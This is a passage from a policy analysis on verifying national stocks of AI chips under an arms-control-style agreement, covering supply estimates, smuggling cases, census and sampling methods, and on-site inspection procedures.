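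Epoch AI has begun to draw up balances of this kind for the whole world. Its *Methodology* for data on chip components describes estimating the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and memory each quarter, then working out how much of each the known AI chips would have used. The share of high-bandwidth memory supply that Epoch could not match to known chips rose to about 38 percent in the last quarter of 2024. According to Epoch's *FAQ* on the same data, this fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of export controls. The 38 percent figure is probably the closest public research has come to measuring material unaccounted for. It may point to a stockpile, but it doesn't show who holds the memory or how many chips will be made with it.

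The figures for 2026 are mainly plans and forecasts. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000, or roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made in 2025. Bloomberg also reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips, which would be 130,000 H100-equivalents if all of them were its current main model. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that US rules would allow Chinese buyers just under a million Nvidia H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. This implies a domestic output of less than half a million, counting only high-end chips. The H200 figure is what US rules would allow, before Beijing's own cap on purchases.

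The number of older chips imported is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022. It calls this one of its least certain figures because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide. Later models designed for China are easier to attribute to Chinese buyers.

### What the records can rule out

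The party in the earlier example declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and might have another 100,000. The verifier estimates from production and sales records that the party has received 1,250,000 in all, including its opening stock, with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake in an estimate) of 15 percent. The party has sold none and has retired an estimated 150,000, with a standard error of 50,000.

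The book stock is 1,250,000 − 150,000 = 1,100,000. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

standard error = √(187,500² + 50,000²) ≈ 194,000

For a one-sided limit with 95 percent confidence, assuming errors that follow a normal distribution, the verifier adds 1.645 standard errors:

upper bound = 1,100,000 + 1.645 × 194,000 ≈ 1,420,000

The records therefore can't rule out 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, or even as many as 420,000. They also don't give good grounds for an accusation, because the total estimated from them exceeds the declared total by about half a standard error. An honest party would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time.

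A standard error of 15 percent is reasonable for this kind of estimate. Epoch's interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2024 implies a standard error of roughly 10 percent, and an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end implies about 21 percent.

Even if the records matched the declared total of 1,000,000 chips exactly, the verifier could rule out another 100,000 undeclared chips only if the overall standard error were below about 61,000. Retirements already contribute a standard error of 50,000, so the standard error in receipts would have to be below about 35,000, or 3 percent. This would require receipt records five times as precise as those in the example.

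The estimate of retired chips then becomes important. Epoch can ignore retirements because sales have grown so quickly that old chips are a small part of the world's stock. Under a cap, a party may buy few new chips, and every chip it claims to have scrapped lets it hold another. In the example, a party that kept all 150,000 of its supposedly retired chips would have a larger undeclared stock than the one the verifier is looking for. Certified destruction would solve this for chips scrapped under the agreement, but not for those the party says it scrapped earlier.

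### Could intelligence agencies get within 5 percent?

Opinions differ on how much better a government could do. Optimists think intelligence agencies could easily estimate a rival's stock to within about 5 percent, which they consider enough for a basic agreement. They don't expect countries to start hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of the stock. Governments that wanted a deal would also have a reason to help each other check the numbers.

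Sceptics note that public estimates vary widely, especially for Huawei, and doubt that American or Chinese intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Sharing production and sales records might not settle the total either, because China could reasonably distrust records created by American chipmakers, and the United States could distrust Chinese ones. Negotiators would have even less chance to resolve these doubts if they were in a hurry.

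If "within 5 percent" means a standard error of 5 percent, the example changes considerably. If the books matched the declared total of 1,000,000, the upper bound would be about 1,082,000, just low enough to exclude another 100,000 chips. If they totaled 1,100,000, the upper bound would be about 1,190,000, and the verifier would still have a gap to explain. An agreement on deep cuts would still need a more accurate count.

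There is a good case for estimating the total from production and sales when Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them. Epoch's estimate, measured in computing power, came within about 7 percent of figures from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang without using private records. An agency that obtained both companies' shipping ledgers could check one against the other and would not have to guess at prices. But a country's holdings are harder to estimate than Nvidia's sales, because resale and smuggling move chips between countries after the first sale. Epoch estimates that between about 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

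For Huawei, the sceptics have the stronger case at present. No company has made a disclosure comparable to Huang's that analysts could use to check the outside estimates, and the Commerce Department's figure, the only government estimate in the comparison, is the lowest. Classified estimates may be better, but outsiders cannot tell. It is also risky to assume that hiding will start late, because a party that expects a cap has a reason to start hiding chips before it signs. Both governments would therefore benefit from collecting and preserving production and sales records now, while companies still keep them for ordinary commercial reasons.

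## Tracing chips that have already been sold

If production and sales records show more chips than the inspectors counted, the verifier has to find out what happened to individual chips, many of which now belong to companies that the chipmaker never dealt with.

### Where the records stop

Nobody kept a central register of AI chips as makers sold them. According to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips should be. An official who found a chip in a data center therefore had no record to check it against.

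A chip usually changes hands several times. The maker sells it to a company that builds servers, which may sell the finished server to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a cloud company or another user, who may later resell it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries. Each company normally knows its own supplier and customer but no one further along the chain. If each chip passes through five companies, each company has usable records for 95 percent of its sales, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 77 percent of chips will have a complete set of records. US rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years, so companies may already have discarded those for the first A100s, sold in 2020.

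Governments also have trouble tracing servers that cross a border. In 2025 Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of servers that had gone to Malaysia. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination, and his government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for more information (Fortune, 2025).

Exporters check their customers mostly before shipping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that these checks can reveal who really owns a buyer but can't monitor what happens to the chips afterwards.

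### Serial numbers and built-in keys

A data center chip normally carries its serial number on a label and in memory that software can read. The number is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can copy it onto a list or another label.

Newer chips also contain a secret cryptographic key for proving their identity, which Nvidia introduced with the H100. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to produce a signature that only that key could have made. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A correct reply shows that a particular genuine chip is running and connected. It doesn't show where the chip is, which requires the location verification described in the next part, on new chips. A chip in a warehouse can't reply until someone plugs it in, and a broken one may never reply.

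Makers also learn about some chips after the sale. A warranty claim usually includes a serial number and an address for the replacement. Makers can also learn who is using a chip from requests for technical support and software licenses. But drivers, the software that lets a computer operate the chip, can generally run without reporting to the maker. If a chip never breaks and its owner never asks for help, the maker may have no record of it after the first sale. Owners of smuggled chips also have a reason to avoid the maker's repair service.

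Site visits give the maker better information, but only about the day of the visit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese company that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, which wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The report still counts the order, about 2,400 chips, among its smuggling cases.

### How many chips have left the recorded path

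The smuggling of US-controlled chips into China is the best available evidence of how far sales records can diverge from actual holdings. Estimates of its scale have risen greatly. In 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly a few thousand, and warned that an organized effort could bring in anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year.

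| Estimate | Period | Central estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | hundreds of chips | not given |
| CNAS, later estimate | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Some of the rise is real, because the United States tightened its controls in October 2023 and demand for AI chips grew, but some probably reflects better evidence. The later estimates are not independent of each other, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

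Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists have alleged were diverted or missing, discounts that figure because some allegations may be false, and then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market, where selling these chips is legal, by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, the vendor count ranges from 38 to 150. The median estimate is about 530,000 with the first method and about 700,000 with the second.

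The detection rate accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's main text puts it between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, smugglers would have moved about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent, or 2.8 million at a rate of 10 percent.

The published interval is probably too narrow. The two methods separately gave lower ends of 180,000 and 230,000, but Epoch AI combined them by averaging their simulated results, which raised the lower end to 290,000. Averaging can justify a narrower range when the errors are independent, but the two methods share some cases. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000, and neither has been fully proven in court.

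Epoch AI's central estimate amounts to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Sales records could therefore be 97 percent accurate worldwide and still be badly wrong about the country the verifier most wants to check.

Few diverted chips show up in open records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were diverted in 2025 alone.

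Sometimes investigators can trace chips only after they reach China. Tax invoices show that a Chinese company acquired about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices do not make clear where the servers came from.

### Three cases and how long they took

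In the best documented of the three cases, Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, a year after the scheme began. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas.

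The owner had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, The Wire China reports. Lenovo calls this a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo's records would have shown an American company buying chips in America. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea agreement, are believed to have reached China. Even after a confession, the number of chips ordered is about four times the number believed to have arrived.

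The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Gerut, 2026). The alleged scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the indictment. BIS had blocked shipments to one of the buyers long before the charges became public. In December 2025, according to the indictment, a contractor misled a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that had already been sent to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and the company is not a defendant.

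The quantity is uncertain here too. The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 chips uncatalogued, or 37 percent of the imports. They could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

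The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Officials also visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Two years after the inquiry began, there was still no public account of where the missing chips were. A treaty verifier might have to resolve hundreds of such gaps at once.

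### The crackdown of November 2026

Unnamed officials told Axios that on November 5, 2026, President Trump authorized action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, for the third time that year, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed such action. Reuters relayed their account in The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The earlier approvals were in May and August, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied the officials' claim that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick about the delay.

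On November 16 the department issued its rule on remote access, which also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In the rule, the department says these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A week later the department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). These were the first additions since October 2025.

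The new licenses should produce better records of future sales. The blacklisting makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more American chips, but it doesn't locate those it already bought. The US government had been investigating Megaspeed for two years but hesitated to act, reportedly in part because it feared a trade dispute with China. A government that had signed a treaty might hesitate for similar reasons to investigate its own companies.

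### How a retroactive census could work

Nobody appears to have taken a census of chips already in use. CNAS proposed the closest thing, a register of exported chips whose owners would have to report any resale, destruction or loss. Malaysia is moving partly in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

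A census under a treaty could have four steps:

1. Every owner declares the serial numbers of its chips and where they are.
2. Every maker supplies a list of the serial numbers it has shipped, with the first buyer of each.
3. The verifier matches the two lists and asks assemblers, distributors and earlier owners about any chip that appears on only one.
4. Inspectors check a sample of the matched chips, using the built-in keys where they exist.

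In the earlier example, the party declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, which for simplicity we can assume are all H100s. The makers' lists show 1,250,000 chips delivered to companies in that country. All the declared serial numbers match, which leaves 250,000 chips to explain. The party says that it scrapped 150,000, exported 70,000, and sold the other 30,000 to domestic companies that have since closed. If recyclers' and warranty records confirm 60,000 of the scrapped chips, and other countries' registers confirm 50,000 of the exports, the verifier still can't account for 140,000 chips, which is more than the undeclared stock of 100,000 it was trying to rule out.

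| Explanation for a missing chip | Evidence that could confirm it | Chips that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| It broke | Warranty return or recycler's record with the serial number | Chips scrapped without paperwork |
| The owner resold it at home | The new owner declares the same serial number | Chips sold to buyers that have closed or can't be found |
| The owner exported it | The importing country's register | Chips sent to countries outside the agreement |
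| An intermediary abroad bought it first | Records from every later seller | Chips whose trail ends with a shell company |

Claims of breakage would be especially hard to dismiss. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use might fail each year, based on the manufacturer's specification and failures in an older supercomputer. At that rate, a party that started with a million chips would lose about 143,000 in three years. The party could repair some of them, but a claim that it had scrapped 150,000 would not look absurd.

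Chips bought through foreign intermediaries never appear among the 1,250,000, because the maker's list would show them going to Singapore, say, or to a company in Houston. The census would therefore have to cover the whole world, and even then it might not show which country has the missing chips. If it matched 95 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a million would remain unmatched, and any party could be holding them.

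People who bought smuggled chips would have little reason to declare them if they could then be prosecuted or lose the chips. A census would therefore probably need an amnesty for past purchases, though the United States might be reluctant to reward companies that had broken its export rules. The census would also be only as reliable as the makers' lists of serial numbers, and Huawei could leave some off its list.

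### Checking a sample

A verifier short of time could check a random sample. CNAS gives a formula for the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip. If *S* is the number of chips on the list, *N* the number missing and *p* the required confidence, then

inspections = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

In an inspection program, owners would mail individual chips to a US office at short notice, and BIS would check their identity and return them within a day or two. If 10,000 of a million exported chips had been smuggled, a random sample of 229 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. CNAS estimated that a full program able to do 30,000 inspections a year would cost roughly $11 million annually.

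A larger gap is even easier to detect. If a list of 1,100,000 chips includes 100,000 that the party has hidden, 25 random checks have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one hidden chip. But the sample must come from the makers' shipment lists, because the hidden chips aren't on the party's own declaration.

A single missing chip also proves very little, since honest owners lose track of some. Suppose 2 percent of chips are missing for innocent reasons. In a sample of 1,000, the verifier would expect about 20 missing chips from an honest party and more than 100 from one that had also hidden 100,000 chips. The verifier could tell the two apart fairly easily if it knew the normal rate of loss, but no census has measured that rate.

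### Many small owners

Tracing gets harder as more people own chips. If 20 companies each hold 5,000 chips, a verifier can account for 100,000 chips by dealing with 20 owners. If the same chips are in eight-chip servers, each with a different owner, the verifier must deal with 12,500 owners. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. That exemption would leave all 12,500 owners uninspected.

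Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes this as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Most computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers. But Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, is concerned about the absolute number of untracked chips, which can grow even if their share stays the same. If 5 percent of chips are untracked, a world stock of 20 million includes one million untracked chips, and a stock of 60 million includes three million.

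Barnett thinks widespread distribution may be irreversible. A government can decide to reveal chips it has hidden in a few secret sites, but nobody can recover chips from thousands of owners with a single decision. He concedes that nobody knows how much distribution would be too much, and concludes that governments should act early.

He proposes stronger enforcement against smuggling, fewer direct sales to small buyers, and cloud access as the main way for those buyers to use AI chips. He also wants governments to require that new chips work only if they continuously confirm their location.

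The documented cases only partly support the argument. Super Micro's customers and Megaspeed account for most of the alleged diversion, and both cases involve very large orders. Moving small buyers to the cloud would not stop a cloud company from diverting its own chips. But investigators are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than thousands of small sales, so small owners may play a larger role than these cases show. A sensible policy would probably combine limits on small sales with closer checks on large intermediaries.

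Barnett describes the costs of his recommendations as "relatively small" but gives no figure for the cost to buyers. For a company that uses a few chips occasionally, renting may well be cheaper than buying. A university that uses chips day and night could pay more to rent them over several years, and a hospital might have to send patient data to an outside provider or give up the work. Foreign buyers would also depend on a cloud company whose government could order it to cut them off.

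## Inspecting declared sites

A verifier can use records to work out how many chips to expect, but someone still has to count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way to do this. Each country reports which data centers house its AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a register of them. Inspectors then visit the sites to check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today, whereas chips that could securely report their own location are probably at least two years away. The difficulty is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

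### What happens during a visit

Avellar sets out a procedure for inspecting exported chips. Adapted to a treaty, it might go like this:

1. The party lists every building that holds AI chips, including warehouses and repair shops.
2. Before a visit, it sends the inspectors the serial numbers of the chips at that site, a floor plan showing each rack, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet them.
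3. The party stops moving chips in or out of the site.
4. The inspectors check the identity of their hosts, walk through every room, compare the racks with the floor plan and count the chips.
5. They choose chips at random, read the serial numbers and test whether the chips work.
6. They seal any chips in storage and install cameras.
7. They photograph what they checked, record any discrepancies and come back later, ideally without warning.

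The fifth step needs care because serial numbers are easy to fake. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly used some of the replicas in an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later in an inspection by the Commerce Department. Before the Commerce Department's inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers. Avellar notes that one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Liaw, one of the defendants, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

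An inspector who had switched on a few of those servers would have discovered the trick. Avellar recommends screening chips by serial number first, then confirming a chip's identity with its built-in key. For chips in a warehouse, inspectors would have to bring or borrow a machine to plug them into.

A government might be able to extract the key from a real chip and put it in a fake. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in current chips are safe from the most capable states. Inspectors could guard against such fakes by disconnecting a server from the network and timing it on a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish quickly.

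### Two audit tests

Auditors check a company's inventory in two directions. They pick items from the list and look for them on the floor, which shows whether the listed items exist. They also pick items on the floor and look for them on the list, which can reveal items the company left out.

| Test | Listed chips that are missing | Unlisted chips in the same building | Chips in an undeclared building |
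|---|---|---|---|
| List to floor | Can find them | Cannot find them | Cannot find them |
| Floor to list | Cannot find them | Can find them | Cannot find them |

Export inspectors mostly want to know whether a chip is still where it should be, so Avellar's procedure picks chips from the list and looks for them at the site. Under an ownership cap, it is more useful to pick chips found at the site and check that they are on the list, since a party that wants to cheat will leave chips off its list.

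Suppose a site lists 20,000 chips and keeps another 2,000 in a side room. Inspectors who choose 300 chips from the list will find all 300. If they instead choose 300 at random from the whole building, about 27 will be unlisted. But if their escorts never show them the side room, they will find none. The floor-to-list test works only if the inspectors know the whole building and choose the locations themselves.

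Neither test reveals anything about chips in other buildings. A verifier who thought before the visits that there was a 20 percent chance of a secret warehouse should still think so after perfect counts. Inspectors might notice a delivery to an unfamiliar address in the shipping logs, but that lead would come from the paperwork rather than the tests, and a careful cheat would keep the delivery out of the logs.

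### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip, according to the CNAS sampling formula.

The required sample depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the length of the list:

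| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the inspectors check 300 chips and find them all, they can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of the listed chips are missing. On a list of 1,000,000 chips, almost 10,000 could still be missing. Missing chips don't put the party over its cap, because it has declared them, but they matter if the agreement also limits training, since they could be running somewhere that nobody monitors. About 1,300 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,300 chips were missing from a list of a million, inspectors would need to check about 2,300.

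The arithmetic also assumes that each check is independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Most H100s sit in servers of eight. If a party removes whole servers, an inspector who opens 38 servers and reads every chip has checked about 300 chips but made only 38 independent checks. With 1 percent of the servers missing, the chance of finding a gap falls from 95 percent to 32 percent. It is better to check one chip in each of 300 servers.

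The same problem arises between sites. Suppose a party has 50 sites with 20,000 chips each, and all 10,000 missing chips belong to one of them. Inspectors who visit five sites chosen at random have a 10 percent chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check. A random sample of 300 chips from the national list would average six per site, so the inspectors would have to visit nearly all 50.

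### Counting each chip once

A party can use the time between visits to have the same chips counted twice. Suppose it lists 20,000 chips at each of two sites but has secretly sent 10,000 of the 40,000 elsewhere. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and find 20,000 chips. The party then moves 10,000 of them to the second site and changes their labels, so the inspectors find 20,000 chips there on Thursday. The inspectors have counted 40,000 chips, but the two sites held only 30,000. Built-in keys would expose the relabeling, though older chips such as the A100 don't have them.

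Under a cap, the opposite trick is more dangerous. A party with 5,000 unlisted chips in one building can truck them out before the inspectors arrive and put them in a building the inspectors have already left. Keys don't help here because the inspectors never see the chips.

One remedy is to visit every site at the same time. With 50 sites and six inspectors per team, this would take 300 inspectors. The alternative is to freeze all the sites and visit them one after another, with guards or cameras at the exits to make sure nothing leaves.

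A freeze would disrupt the party's work fairly little, because the chips could keep computing and only repairs would have to wait. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace fewer than two a week. Even at the 5 percent annual failure rate that CNAS estimated for heavily used A100s, it would replace only about 19 a week.

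New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, used a freeze of this kind. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving the missiles and other items they might inspect. A chip treaty would also need rules for moving chips between inspections. Scher and colleagues would require approval for every planned transfer, in addition to the 14 days' notice.

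### Seals and cameras

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't stop them from opening it. Seals suit chips in storage, because inspectors don't have to recount the 1,000 chips in a container if its seal is intact. Seals are less practical on running servers, which technicians sometimes have to open.

For active data centers, Scher and Thiergart propose cameras aimed at the chips and jointly monitored gates where inspectors can check what enters and leaves. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them, and estimate that such a system could be ready in less than two years. There is a precedent for continuous monitoring in the START nuclear treaty of 1991.

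Cameras have a long history in arms control. The IAEA uses them in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at stands for testing missile engines. The newer danger is that a party could replace the live picture with a video generated by AI. Avellar suggests several defenses:

- Each camera carries a cryptographic certificate that identifies it as the source of the footage.
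- Each camera is in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with it appears on film.
- Laser scanners watch the same area, which means that a cheat has to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

Where permanent cameras aren't practical, an inspector could ask a staff member over video to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar rates both video methods as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective.

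Inspectors could also request particular chips between visits, much as in the mail-in program CNAS proposed. Avellar would give owners 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, and would lend them a replacement from a reserve. But this is another list-to-floor test, because inspectors can only request chips whose serial numbers they know.

### Checking the building

To make the floor-to-list test reliable, inspectors have to confirm that the floor plan is complete. The IAEA does something similar when it checks a nuclear plant against the design the state submitted.

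The simplest check is to measure the building's floor space and compare it with the plan. Suppose a building has 6,000 square meters of floor space, but the rooms, corridors and walls on the plan add up to only 5,200. If a rack with its share of the aisle takes up 2.5 square meters and holds 32 chips, the unaccounted-for 800 square meters could hold about 10,000 chips.

A site's power use provides a second check. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20,000 of them use 28 megawatts. A site that lists 20,000 H100s but uses 42 megawatts is using 14 megawatts more than expected, enough to run another 10,000. The extra power may have an innocent explanation, since many data centers also contain ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues want parties to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, mainly to make it easier to check how the chips are used,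 but this would also make the power figures easier to interpret. They concede that mixing is common today and that the difficulty of separating the machines might outweigh the benefits.

Power readings would miss chips that are switched off, so inspectors would still have to check every room and return after any building work.

A building's capacity can also show that chips have left a site. Avellar points out that inspectors may know roughly how many chips a site should have, even without a reliable list. If the building couldn't hold that many, something is probably wrong.

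### Gathering chips into fewer sites

Inspection is much easier when the chips are in a few large buildings. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to put every cluster above their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger ones, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

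Suppose a party has 900,000 chips in 45 large data centers and another 100,000 in rooms that hold 100 each. Inspectors have to cover 1,045 sites, and 1,000 of them account for only a tenth of the chips. If the party moves those chips into five more large data centers, the number of sites falls to 50.

Consolidation also makes violations easier to prove. Under a simple ownership cap, a verifier that finds 500 unlisted chips in a basement still has to show that the party's total exceeds the cap. If all clusters have to be in declared facilities, finding the chips there is enough to prove a violation.

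But consolidation doesn't reveal chips that a party holds back. Moving the chips may also take longer than 120 days, because the receiving data centers might have to expand first. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which parties would declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but would also give a cheating party more time to hide chips.

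Military and intelligence agencies would probably resist most strongly. The draft would let inspectors use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might find this unfair. They also consider it an advantage that other countries could disable consolidated chips more easily if a party persistently broke the agreement. A government that feared an attack could see that as a good reason not to sign.

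### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover the sites a party has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to an undeclared site, usually after intelligence or satellite images raise suspicion.

The best-known rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it must give them some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. About five days can therefore pass between the notice and the inspectors' first access.

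No state is known to have used this right. Governments may fear revealing how they learned about a site, provoking a request in return, or looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The convention has worked much better at declared sites. Members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to Scher and colleagues.

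New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but only at sites that a party had declared, either currently or in the past. It worked without challenge inspections of undeclared sites partly because satellites can see missile silos and submarines in port, an advantage that a verifier looking for chips doesn't have. The two countries carried out 328 inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, which shows that even a well-tested inspection system depends on the parties' continued consent.

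Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them faster. A party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The surveillance is essential because chips are easy to move. A cluster of 10,000 chips, with eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If crews can remove 60 servers an hour, they can empty the building in about 21 hours. Chemical weapons can leave traces that inspectors can find in samples, whereas chips leave only empty racks, heavy power cables and cooling equipment, which a party could explain as preparations for a new data center.

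The draft's voting rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though they are the two countries that most need to check each other. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would leave the original suspicion unresolved. The chemical convention's rule is far better for the verifier, though the two countries might refuse to sign an agreement that included it.

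The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. If a verifier suspected 200 buildings equally and one of them contained a hidden cluster, a full year of inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

### Access and secrecy

Inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their government in a war. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this dilemma to explain why arms control is rare, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The problem is worst when a country can't check compliance from outside and the same building houses both permitted and prohibited activities.

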